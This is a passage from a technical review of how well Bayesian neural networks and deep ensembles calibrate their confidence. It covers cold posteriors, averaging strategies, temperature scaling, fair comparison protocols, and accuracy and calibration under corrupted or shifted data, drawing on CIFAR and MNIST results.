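They tested several explanations for the effect. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the assumed prior and likelihood, $T = 1$ was best, as theory predicts, and their sampler agreed closely with HMC. On the real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. The number of samples did not explain it either, because they estimated that even an infinite ensemble at $T = 1$ would do worse than a cold one. They suspected their standard normal prior, under which a typical network assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, but changing the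 prior's variance did not remove the effect.

### Competing explanations

In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) attribute the benefit of cooling to wrong assumptions about label noise. Benchmarks such as CIFAR have high-quality labels, so labelling the same image again would rarely give a different answer. Common priors allow for much more ambiguity, which makes the Bayesian prediction underconfident, as in the earlier example of a uniform prior on mostly clear-cut cells. Cooling partly corrects this underconfidence.

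The way people build a data set can have a similar effect. Suppose a data set includes an image only if three people independently choose the same label. The probability that all three choose label $y$ is $p(y \mid x, \theta)^3$, so each recorded label provides as much evidence as three independent labels. Counting it only once makes the model too uncertain, and setting $T = 1/3$ for the likelihood would correct this.

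Data augmentation may also cause the cold-posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues trained the ResNet on randomly flipped and shifted images but counted each original image once. Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence of the effect using HMC without augmentation, and they call the effect largely an artifact of augmentation. But Wenzel and colleagues' text network also did better at temperatures below 1, and they describe its likelihood as free of such modifications. With a network of the same design, Izmailov and colleagues' HMC samples were 86.6% accurate on IMDB at $T = 1$, compared with 82.0% for Wenzel and colleagues, so the sampler or the prior may matter too.

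Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that the approximation alone can produce the effect, even with a correct prior and likelihood. They study linear regression with a diagonal Gaussian. For example, let the output be $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ plus noise of variance 1, give each parameter a prior variance of 1, and suppose all 50 training inputs have $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The data then determine the sum of the parameters well but reveal nothing about their difference:

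| New input | Exact variance of the prediction | Diagonal Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1,\; x_2 = 1$ (familiar) | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| $x_1 = 1,\; x_2 = -1$ (unfamiliar) | 2.0 | 0.039 |

On familiar inputs the approximation is too uncertain by a factor of about two, and $T = 0.5$ corrects it. On unfamiliar inputs it is already about 50 times too narrow, and cooling makes this worse. The temperature that gives the best calibration on a familiar test set may therefore be harmful when the data change. Odgers and colleagues prove a general version of the result for familiar inputs: if every parameter has the same prior variance, the diagonal Gaussian's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least the exact value. The proof covers regression with a linear model, so for neural classifiers this mechanism is plausible but not established.

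The most recent comparison also points to the approximation as a cause of the cold-posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested seven methods with four families of prior on three image data sets, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The choice of method mattered much more than the prior family, which made little difference even between priors with very different tails. Diagonal Gaussians, including those trained with IVON, showed a strong cold-posterior effect, and the Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Ensembles trained together with a term that pushes their parameters apart were much less sensitive to temperature.

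Augmentation therefore cannot fully explain the effect, at least for variational methods. The prior could still be a cause, because Cheng and colleagues tested only simple families of priors and kept each family's settings fixed. They cite 2022 work in which heavier-tailed priors reduced the effect for networks sampled with noisy gradients. They also chose training settings by validation accuracy, which may not favour good calibration.

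Temperature should matter less when the data determine the parameters well. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of Bayesian reinforcement learning, cites a proof that temperature does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample. A network with more parameters than training examples may be far from meeting those conditions.

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first and then tuning the posterior temperature on validation data, before working on the prior. Log loss is a better criterion than accuracy for calibration. A builder could try temperatures such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01, choose the one with the lowest held-out log loss for the averaged prediction, and then check whether temperature scaling still helps. Each new posterior temperature usually requires another training or sampling run, which temperature scaling does not.

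### How many networks to average

Huang and colleagues used 20 networks for prediction. If a label's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the posterior, the average of 20 independent draws has a standard error of 0.045. Reducing that error to 0.02 takes 100 networks.

This noise also biases confidence upwards, because the classifier reports the highest of the averaged probabilities, and chance makes one of them too high. Suppose there are two labels and each network gives the first a probability of 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chance. The full posterior average is 0.5, but a finite ensemble is more confident on average:

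| Networks | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.575 |
| 20 | 0.535 |
| 100 | 0.516 |
| All | 0.500 |

The bias arises only where different draws of the ensemble could predict different labels. If every network gives the highest probability to the same label, the ensemble's confidence still varies from draw to draw, but its expected value is correct.

Samples from one chain resemble their neighbours, so they carry less information than independent draws. If the correlation between successive samples is 0.5 and halves with each further step, 20 samples carry about as much information as 7 independent ones. Saving networks further apart in the chain helps more than saving many similar ones.

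Developers can estimate how much a larger ensemble would help by plotting held-out log loss against $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of networks, and extending the curve to $1/M = 0$. Wenzel and colleagues did this for their ResNet at posterior temperature $T = 1$, and estimated that log loss would fall from 0.358 with 27 networks to 0.341 with infinitely many. If the gap from the infinite ensemble shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, doubling the number of networks would remove about half of it. The final calibration test and any temperature scaling should use the same number of networks as the deployed system, because a correction fitted to 50 networks may leave an ensemble of five overconfident.

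### Averaging probabilities or logits

The Bayesian formula averages probabilities. Some implementations instead average the logits and then apply softmax, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each label's probabilities and rescaling the results so they add up to one.

Averaging the logits can give a very different confidence from averaging the probabilities. In the earlier example, three networks gave label A probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30, which average 0.747. With two labels, the gaps between the logits are 4.60, 2.94 and −0.85. Their average is 2.23, which gives a confidence of 0.903. The logit average has the better expected log loss if A is correct in more than about 83% of such cases. Otherwise, the probability average does.

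When there are two labels and every member predicts the same one, averaging logits never gives lower confidence than averaging probabilities. But with logit averaging, one extreme member can outweigh the others. If three networks assign label A probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.001, the average probability is 0.534 and the ensemble predicts A. Averaging the logits gives A a probability of only 0.20, so the ensemble predicts B.

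Averaging logits can remove the whole benefit of the ensemble when the posterior is around a single solution. In the linearized Laplace approximation, for example, the logits have a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained network's logits, so averaging them gives the original prediction. For separately trained networks that are already well calibrated, averaging probabilities causes underconfidence, which the higher confidence of logit averaging might offset. This correction would be empirical, and the builder should compare it with averaging probabilities and then applying temperature scaling. The builder can use the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as the logits for temperature scaling.

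Majority voting discards still more information. Hauptvogel and Igel found that it was nearly as accurate as averaging probabilities, with 79.1% against 79.3% for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. But the share of votes is a poor measure of confidence. If five networks each give the same label a probability of 0.6, and that label wins every vote, its vote share is 1.0 while its average probability is 0.6.

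## Comparing the ensemble with a single network on familiar data

An ensemble of 20 networks needs about 20 times as much computation per prediction as a single network, while temperature scaling adds almost nothing. Builders therefore need to know whether an ensemble is better than a temperature-scaled single network, as well as an uncorrected one. This section compares them on familiar data, meaning new examples from the same distribution as the training data. In the most direct test, on CIFAR-100, the ensemble had much better accuracy and log loss, but the single network had a slightly lower ECE.

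### A fair protocol

A fair comparison needs four predictors: the single network and the ensemble, each before and after temperature scaling. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the labelled data into training, validation and test sets, and use the same split for all four predictors.
2. Give the single network and the ensemble the same number of tuning trials, and choose their settings by the same criterion, such as validation log loss.
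3. Repeat the training of both from several random seeds. Thirty trained networks provide 30 single networks but only one deep ensemble of 30, so the ensemble needs repeats of its own.
4. Fit one temperature to each single network and one to each ensemble's averaged probabilities, using held-out data.
5. Compute accuracy, log loss, the Brier score and ECE for all four on the same test cases.

Arsenii Ashukha and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should compare the log loss of ensembling methods only after temperature scaling. Without it, a method can look better just because its overall confidence suits the test set, an advantage its rivals could match by fitting a single number, the temperature. The unscaled results are still worth reporting because they show what a user who never recalibrates would get.

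Testing the single network and the ensemble on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the clinic tests both on 1,000 images and finds accuracies of 80% for the single network and 83% for the ensemble. If each had been tested on its own 1,000 images, the difference of 3 points would have a standard error of 1.7 points. On shared images, only those that exactly one predictor gets right affect the difference. If the ensemble alone is right on 60 images and the single network alone on 30, the standard error is about $\sqrt{90} = 9.5$ images, or 0.95 points. The difference is then about three standard errors. This standard error covers only the choice of test images, so the clinic would still need the repeated training runs to see how much the difference depends on the random start.

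After temperature scaling, the ensemble and the single network may both have an ECE close to what sampling noise alone would produce, so log loss and the Brier score are better for judging which is more useful.

### A variational ensemble on CIFAR-100

Huang and colleagues compared a single network with a Bayesian ensemble on CIFAR-100, using a 40-layer Wide ResNet (WideResNet-40-2) for both. They trained on 45,000 images, used 5,000 to choose settings and tested on 10,000. Both methods trained for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, learning rates and image augmentation. The ensemble came from a variational method whose approximate posterior was a diagonal Gaussian. The prior gave each parameter a mean of zero and a variance of 0.001, and the weight $\beta$ on the KL term was 0.00035. The variational method sampled one network at each training step and averaged the predictions of 20 at test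 time.

The ensemble had slightly higher accuracy than the single network and a lower ECE, computed with 15 confidence groups. Both used the same training recipe, so this is a reasonably fair comparison of the uncorrected predictors.

Huang and colleagues then added a calibration penalty to the training loss of both. The basic form of the penalty is

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \Bigl(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\, e^{-|r_i - r_j|/0.4}\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

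where $r_i$ is the confidence on training example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The exponential gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. If every example has the same confidence, the penalty is just the gap between accuracy and confidence. Ten examples with confidence 0.9, of which seven are right, give a penalty of 0.2.

Huang and colleagues added the term $\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ to the single network's loss. For the ensemble, they added the average of this term over the approximate posterior, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{E}(\theta)]$, to the usual variational objective. For each method, they chose the $\lambda$ with the lowest validation ECE among those that reduced accuracy by no more than 1.5%, which gave 4 for the single network and 0.8 for the ensemble. The penalty cut ECE by more than 20% for the single network and by 50% for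 the ensemble.

The plain ensemble left at least half of its calibration error uncorrected. Exact Bayesian averaging with a correct prior and likelihood would, on average, leave no calibration error for a penalty to remove. The improvement suggests that the prior, the likelihood or the diagonal Gaussian was wrong, although the experiment does not show which.

The added term penalizes the calibration error of each network rather than that of their averaged prediction. If the networks disagreed strongly, calibrating each one would leave the ensemble underconfident. The large fall in ECE suggests that they disagreed too little for averaging to remove their overconfidence, which is plausible for networks sampled from a Gaussian around one solution.

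The experiments used a weighted version of the penalty, which averages separately over right and wrong decisions so that a few errors still count. If every example has confidence $r$, the weighted penalty equals $|2r - 1|$, whatever the accuracy. It is lowest at a confidence of 0.5, and it is 0.8 at a confidence of 0.9, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. This pull towards lower confidence can be useful during training, because a network might be right on 99% of its training examples and the basic penalty would then push its confidence up towards 0.99. But because of this pull, the improvement may come largely from a general reduction in confidence, which temperature scaling could provide without retraining.

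Huang and colleagues did not include temperature-scaled versions of either predictor or report how much results varied across random seeds. The penalized single network is probably a weak substitute for a temperature-scaled one. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling cut a ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 by about 92%, although that network differed from Huang and colleagues' and was very overconfident before scaling.

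Huang repeated the penalty experiments in his thesis with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A larger penalty again lowered ECE for both the single network and the ensemble, with similar accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble was more sensitive to the size of the penalty, possibly because the penalty interacts with the prior. The penalized ensemble still had a lower ECE than the plain ensemble over a wide range of settings.

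The earlier *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning* (Huang, Park and Simeone, 2023) tested the same idea on 20 Newsgroups and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a pre-trained ResNet-18, fine-tuned for three epochs. The Bayesian ensemble had a lower ECE than the single network on both data sets, and the penalty improved both predictors. On 20 Newsgroups, the penalized ensemble's ECE was more than 2 percentage points below that of the penalized single network. An ensemble can therefore remain better calibrated than a single network when both are trained with the same penalty.

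*Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems* (2026) uses a training loss that penalizes confident errors and uncertain correct decisions, then adjusts the trained model with a form of temperature scaling. It reports consistent improvements in calibration on pneumonia, diabetic retinopathy and skin lesions.

### Comparing predictors that can refuse to answer

Huang and colleagues also trained a small selector network to reject inputs on which it predicted that confidence and accuracy would differ. The selector used the classifier's confidence and four measures of how unusual the input was compared with the training data. Ordinary selective classifiers keep the inputs with the highest confidence, but this selector could also keep an input with a confidence of 0.4 if it predicted that such decisions would be right 40% of the time.

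The full system combined the Bayesian ensemble, the calibration penalty, the selector and extra training meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar images. Compared with the single network, it improved accuracy by 25% and reduced ECE by 20%, but it rejected about half of the CIFAR-100 test images. The single network had to classify every image, so these figures do not measure how much the ensemble contributed.

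A fairer comparison gives both predictors a selector and has them reject the same share of images. In Huang's thesis, the Bayesian ensembles still had higher accuracy and lower ECE than the single network when each rejected 60% of the images. But the ensembles had also received the extra training on unfamiliar images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

### All four predictors on CIFAR-100

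Rahaman and Thiery come closest to the fair protocol. They trained ResNets on the full CIFAR-100 training set, without mixup, and combined them into a deep ensemble. The table gives their results for the four predictors and for an ensemble that gives each member its own temperature before averaging. The Brier score here sums over all 100 labels.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
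|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble, uncorrected | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |
| Ensemble of temperature-scaled members | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |

Before temperature scaling, the ensemble is better on every measure. Rahaman and Thiery note that early studies of deep ensembles usually made this comparison, and so concluded that averaging by itself improves calibration. After temperature scaling, the single network has the lower ECE, by 0.013. Part of that difference may be chance, since the scaled single networks' ECEs varied by about 0.004 and the table has only one ensemble. But there is no sign that averaging improved ECE more than a fitted temperature did.

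The ensemble keeps a large advantage in log loss, with a difference of 0.30 when both predictors are temperature-scaled. Temperature scaling lowers the single network's log loss by 0.10, while averaging lowers it by 0.39. The geometric mean of the probability given to the true label is 0.34 for the scaled single network and 0.46 for the scaled ensemble.

Averaging also seems to have turned overconfidence of about 10 points into underconfidence of about 6, a change that the uncorrected ensemble's lower ECE does not show. The members' average confidence was at most 70.8% + 9.8% = 80.6%, and the ensemble's average confidence cannot be higher than that. Since the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, it could have been overconfident by at most 2.2 points on average. Its ECE was 5.9 points, so it was probably underconfident. This fits Rahaman and Thiery's finding that the best temperature for the averaged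 prediction was below 1 in all their experiments.

### Little training data and mixup

Averaging should in theory help most when training data are scarce, and Rahaman and Thiery tested this case in their main experiments. They used 1,000 labelled images each from CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, Imagenette and Imagewoof. For CIFAR-100 and a set of retinal photographs, they used 5,000. From each of these totals, they set aside between 50 and 500 images to fit the temperature. Each ensemble had 30 networks.

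In one set of tests, the individual networks were underconfident on CIFAR-10, overconfident on CIFAR-100 and close to calibrated on Imagewoof. Averaging lowered confidence on all three data sets, so it improved calibration only on CIFAR-100.

Training with mixup made the ensembles more underconfident, because mixup lowers each network's confidence and averaging lowers it again. With strong mixup, the uncorrected ensembles had much better log loss and Brier scores than a temperature-scaled single network but much worse ECE. Fitting a temperature after averaging kept the improvements in log loss and Brier score and could halve the ensemble's ECE. On CIFAR-10, ensembles corrected this way also did better with mixup than without it. Underconfidence is therefore not a reason to avoid mixup if held-out labels are available to correct the ensemble.

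Rahaman and Thiery repeated the comparisons 50 times with different validation images but the same training images, so the repeats show how much the choice of validation set matters but provide little information about variation between training sets. This choice can matter a lot with only 50 validation images. If a classifier is right 70% of the time, its accuracy on 50 images has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the fitted temperature can easily leave confidence several points too high or too low. Corrections with more parameters than a single temperature overfitted these small validation sets. Fitting the temperature on the training images instead also failed, even with different amounts of mixup.

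Methods with a more explicit Bayesian interpretation showed the same pattern. Rahaman and Thiery trained SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout with mixup on the full CIFAR training sets, and compared 20 individual models with their ensemble:

| Data | Method | Average ECE of individual models | ECE of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.066 | 0.076 |
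| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR-100 | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.049 | 0.091 |

All four ensembles were less well calibrated than their members, because the members were already underconfident. These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, who trained with ordinary flips and crops instead of mixup. A builder can usually predict whether an ensemble will be better or worse calibrated than a single network by checking whether a single network trained the same way is overconfident, and by how much.

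Rahaman and Thiery suspect that a related mechanism is behind the cold-posterior effect. If averaging makes predictions underconfident, a colder posterior may help partly by raising confidence again. One could test this by fitting a temperature to the averaged predictions at each posterior temperature. If the cold posterior's advantage then disappeared, general underconfidence would be enough to explain it. Some of the advantage would probably remain in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, because the ensemble at $T = 1$ was also less accurate, and rescaling the averaged predictions doesn't change their accuracy.

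### Errors that depend on distance from the training data

A low overall ECE can hide errors that vary with the type of input, even on familiar data. Rahaman and Thiery sorted the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by their distance to the nearest of 1,000 training images. They measured distance in a 128-dimensional representation learned without labels, because raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity.

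For ensembles of 30 networks with every amount of mixup, accuracy fell faster than confidence as distance increased. Temperature scaling each member removed most of the differences between the amounts of mixup, but the predictions still became relatively more overconfident with distance.

An ensemble can therefore be underconfident on test images that resemble its training images and overconfident on less familiar ones. This weakens the main theoretical argument for choosing averaging instead of temperature scaling, that disagreement between networks should lower confidence by the right amount on each input. In these experiments, the networks disagreed more where the data were sparse, but not enough to match the fall in accuracy. Besides using the usual reliability diagram, a builder can group the test cases by distance from the training data and compare average confidence with accuracy in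 each group.

### Recalibrating before or after averaging

The order of averaging and temperature scaling can matter more than the choice between a single network and an ensemble. The following figures are invented to show why:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members | 80% | 90% |
| Their ensemble | 83% | 84% |
| Members corrected first | 80% | 80% |
| Ensemble of corrected members | 83% | 75% |

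Averaging the uncorrected members lowers confidence by 6 points and raises accuracy by 3, which removes 9 of their 10 points of overconfidence. Averaging the corrected members lowers confidence by 5 points and raises accuracy by 3, so the ensemble is underconfident by 8 points.

Rahaman and Thiery's results on the full CIFAR-100 data follow this pattern. Scaling each member before averaging gave an ECE of 0.132, compared with 0.059 for no scaling and 0.034 for scaling afterwards. It also raised the ensemble's log loss from 0.782 to 0.859. If the scaled members' average confidence matched their accuracy of 70.8%, and the ensemble was underconfident throughout, then averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points and lowered confidence by about 5.6, which together account for the ECE of 13.2 points.

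A builder can avoid this by averaging the probabilities and then fitting a temperature to the result. With two labels, a temperature of 0.69 raises a confidence of 0.75 to 0.83. Alternatively, the builder can apply the same temperature to every member before averaging. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* recommends choosing this shared temperature to give the best log loss after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery found that the best shared temperature left the members slightly overconfident, so that their average was close to calibrated.

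Scaling after averaging depends only on the networks' average probabilities, whereas the result of applying a shared temperature before averaging also depends on how much the networks disagree. Suppose three networks all give label A a probability of 0.75 on one image. On another image, they give it 0.99, 0.95 and 0.31, which also average 0.75. With a temperature of 0.5, scaling after averaging raises the confidence to 0.90 on both images. Applying the same temperature before averaging also gives 0.90 on the first image, where the networks agree. On the second, it changes the three probabilities to 0.9999, 0.997 and 0.168, which lowers the average to 0.72.

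Averages of calibrated members are too cautious when the members agree, so it seems sensible to treat agreement as extra evidence. In Rahaman and Thiery's low-data experiments, however, the two methods performed about equally well, and both beat scaling the members separately. Rahaman and Thiery prefer scaling after averaging because it is slightly simpler. It also never changes the ensemble's decision. Replacing the average with a median, or leaving out extreme predictions before averaging, brought no consistent gain.

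With enough held-out data, a developer could fit two temperatures, one shared by all members before averaging and another applied to the averaged prediction. This would control the members' confidence and the final confidence separately. The extra temperature is worth keeping only if it lowers log loss on data not used to fit either one.

### What an ensemble adds after recalibration

The advantage that remains is mainly better accuracy and better separation of likely correct decisions from likely errors, neither of which ECE measures. Suppose temperature scaling makes both of the clinic's predictors perfectly calibrated on two-label images. The single network has a confidence of 0.95 on half the images and 0.65 on the other half, so its accuracy is 80%. The ensemble has a confidence of 0.95 on 60% of the images and 0.65 on the rest, so its accuracy is 83%. Both have an ECE of zero, but the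 ensemble has a log loss of 0.378, compared with 0.423 for the single network.

At the clinic's prices, skipping the review of an image with confidence 0.95 costs 0.5 on average, and reviewing one with confidence 0.65 costs 1. The average cost per image is 0.75 for the single network and 0.70 for the ensemble. The clinic should use the ensemble if the extra computation costs less than the 0.05 saved per image.

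The clinic would lose this saving if it corrected the ensemble's members separately. The ensemble would then be underconfident by 8 points, so its confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.87. That is below the review threshold of 0.9, so the clinic would review every image.

The CIFAR-100 results suggest that the advantage can be large, since the two scaled predictors differ by 7.6 points of accuracy and 0.30 in log loss. The advantage may be much smaller for a variational ensemble around one solution. Huang and colleagues found only a slight gain in accuracy, and averaging with IVON added just 0.6 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Such an ensemble could still separate right decisions from wrong ones better than a single network does, but showing this requires comparing their log loss after temperature scaling.

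A single network that uses as much computation as the ensemble is also a relevant comparison. Taiga Abe and colleagues found that a larger single network with the same accuracy as an ensemble had equally good uncertainty estimates, which suggests that averaging may have no special benefit at a given accuracy. If a network is already accurate enough and the only goal is calibrated confidence on familiar data, temperature scaling is the sensible first choice. An ensemble is worth testing if the scaled network's accuracy or log loss is still not good enough.

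## Testing calibration when the data change

A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar data can become badly overconfident when the data change. In most benchmarks, a deep ensemble becomes overconfident more slowly than a single network, even one corrected by temperature scaling. But ensembles barely help some fine-tuned text classifiers, and networks sampled from a nearly exact posterior can be much less accurate than a single network on corrupted images.

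### How to run the test

Suppose the clinic plans to buy a new camera, and its classifier will make more mistakes on the new images. The classifier can stay calibrated only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy. The clinic can test for this in advance:

1. Train the single network and the ensemble on the original data, fit any temperature on original validation data, and then freeze both.
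2. Make copies of the test images with a corruption, such as blur or noise, at increasing strengths.
3. Collect labelled images that differ for natural reasons, such as images from another hospital.
4. Compute accuracy, average confidence, ECE and log loss for every predictor on each set.

Corrupted copies of images keep their original labels, and the clinic can control the size of the change. Natural changes often affect the equipment, the patients and the frequency of each condition at once, so results on corrupted images may not hold for natural changes.

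The direction of the error matters too. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses a signed ECE, which leaves out the absolute values. The sum over groups then reduces to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence on average.

Temperature scaling can fail this test because a temperature that suits the original images may not suit the new ones. Suppose a two-label network has a gap of 2.77 between its logits on the original images and is right on 80% of them. A temperature of 2 gives the correct confidence of 0.80. With the new camera, the gap shrinks to 2.4 and accuracy falls to 65%. The same temperature now gives a confidence of 0.77, which is 12 points too high. The right temperature would be 3.9, but the clinic can't find that out without labels for the new images.

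### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five strengths. They also tested a network that predicts ad clicks, using 37 million examples from the company Criteo. To imitate changes in these data, they replaced categorical features with random values at increasing rates. Their deep ensembles had ten members.

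The table gives the median ECE over the changed data sets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |
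| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 / 0.187 | – | 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.127 / 0.162 |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original images and under mild corruption. The lower quartile of its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble. But its ECE rose faster than the ensemble's as the corruption became stronger. On the advertising data, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without it.

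The deep ensemble had the best results overall, but not on every measure. Dropout had a slightly lower median ECE on CIFAR-10 and was clearly better calibrated on the advertising data, where the ensemble's ECE was no better than the single network's. However, the ensemble had a much better median log loss there, at 0.552 against 0.788. Ovadia and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the ensemble, so the comparison omits one of the four predictors in a fair protocol.

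Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members, although the Brier score kept improving slightly up to 50 members. Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits from MNIST, despite having the lowest accuracy on the original digits. Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference hard to train on larger problems, including ImageNet. They warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not predict their ranking elsewhere.

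Restricting the uncertainty to the last layer saves computation but can remove the benefit. Both last-layer methods had a higher median ECE than the plain network on CIFAR-10, and they also did worse than the plain network on newsgroup posts. In the newsgroup test, Ovadia and colleagues trained on ten topics and tested on posts about ten others. Every decision on the new topics was therefore wrong, and the classifier should have become much less certain. Only the deep ensemble was consistently more uncertain on the new topics.

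Even the best method can fail badly on inputs from classes absent from the training data. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received DNA from 60 other classes. The best method's predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time.

### Why posterior samples can fail on corrupted images

Averaging over a more exact posterior can make predictions less accurate than a single network's when the data are unfamiliar. In the HMC study on CIFAR-10, the samples beat a single network by more than 5 percentage points on ordinary test images, but on strongly pixelated images they were only 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can happen.

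Their simplest example uses MNIST, where some pixels near the edge are black in every training image:

1. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights that connect it to the first hidden layer have no effect on any training prediction.
2. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of these weights, and their posterior is identical to their prior.
3. Each sampled network has random values for these weights, drawn from the prior.
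4. When noise makes the pixels non-zero, each network multiplies them by its random weights and passes the result on to later layers.

A single network trained with weight decay avoids the problem. Weight decay reduces to zero the weights that don't help fit the training data, so the noisy pixels don't affect the network's output. The members of a deep ensemble need weight decay too, because without it these weights would stay at their random starting values.

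Averaging many networks would cancel the random contributions in a linear model, but it does not in a network with ReLUs. Suppose a hidden unit receives −1 from the rest of the image, so its output is zero without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 is then added to 100 black pixels, whose weights each have a prior variance of 0.01. Across the sampled networks, these pixels add a random amount with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01 \times 3^2} = 3$ to the unit's input. The ReLU cuts off the negative values, so the unit's average output rises from 0 to 0.76, and averaging more networks does not remove this error.

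The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference between them. The difference keeps its prior spread and affects predictions as soon as noise makes the pixels unequal. In convolutional networks, the relation only has to hold within the small patches that each filter covers. Noise easily breaks such relations, while moving the whole image leaves its patches almost unchanged. This fits the results on MNIST, where noise greatly lowered HMC's accuracy but shifting and rotating the digits lowered it much less. Brightening the images, which also makes black pixels non-zero, reduced accuracy even more than Gaussian noise.

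Some cruder approximations avoid much of the damage. Deep ensembles average networks that have each set the unused weights close to zero. A diagonal Gaussian usually makes the difference of two weights as narrow as their sum, as in the earlier regression example. It can still reproduce the prior for a pixel that is always black. Izmailov and colleagues report these accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST:

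| Corruption | Single network | Diagonal Gaussian | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Very small training sets can cause the same failure without any corruption, because the test data vary in many directions that the training data leave unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and the single network was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000, both were about 90% accurate.

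### A prior that follows the data

The proposed remedy is to make the prior narrow in directions where the training inputs do not vary. For the weights $w$ leading into a unit of the first layer, Izmailov and colleagues use

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall width, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. For two pixels that are always equal and each have a variance of 1, the prior variance is $2\alpha + \epsilon$ along the direction that changes both weights equally, and only $\epsilon$ along the direction that changes them oppositely. Convolutional networks use the covariance of image patches instead. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

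This prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in accuracy, ECE and log loss. Cold posteriors and priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem. But the new prior left HMC less accurate than a single network on images with altered contrast, and by itself it did little for a convolutional network on MNIST. It also can't help when the training data contain a misleading clue. When ten added pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards, the new prior brought no clear improvement, because those pixels vary a lot in the training data and the prior therefore allows them large weights.

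### Accuracy and calibration under corruption

Poor accuracy does not necessarily mean poor calibration. Seligmann and colleagues tested several methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and included the original HMC samples. In the table, strength 5 is the strongest corruption:

| Method | Signed ECE, original images | Signed ECE, strength 5 | ECE, strength 5 | Accuracy, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
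| Single network | −0.045 | −0.217 | 0.217 | 68.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.003 | −0.075 | 0.075 | 73.3% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | −0.046 | −0.268 | 0.268 | 58.4% |
| SWAG | 0.042 | −0.012 | 0.018 | 69.6% |
| MultiSWAG | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 72.8% |
| HMC | 0.068 | −0.054 | 0.055 | 59.2% |

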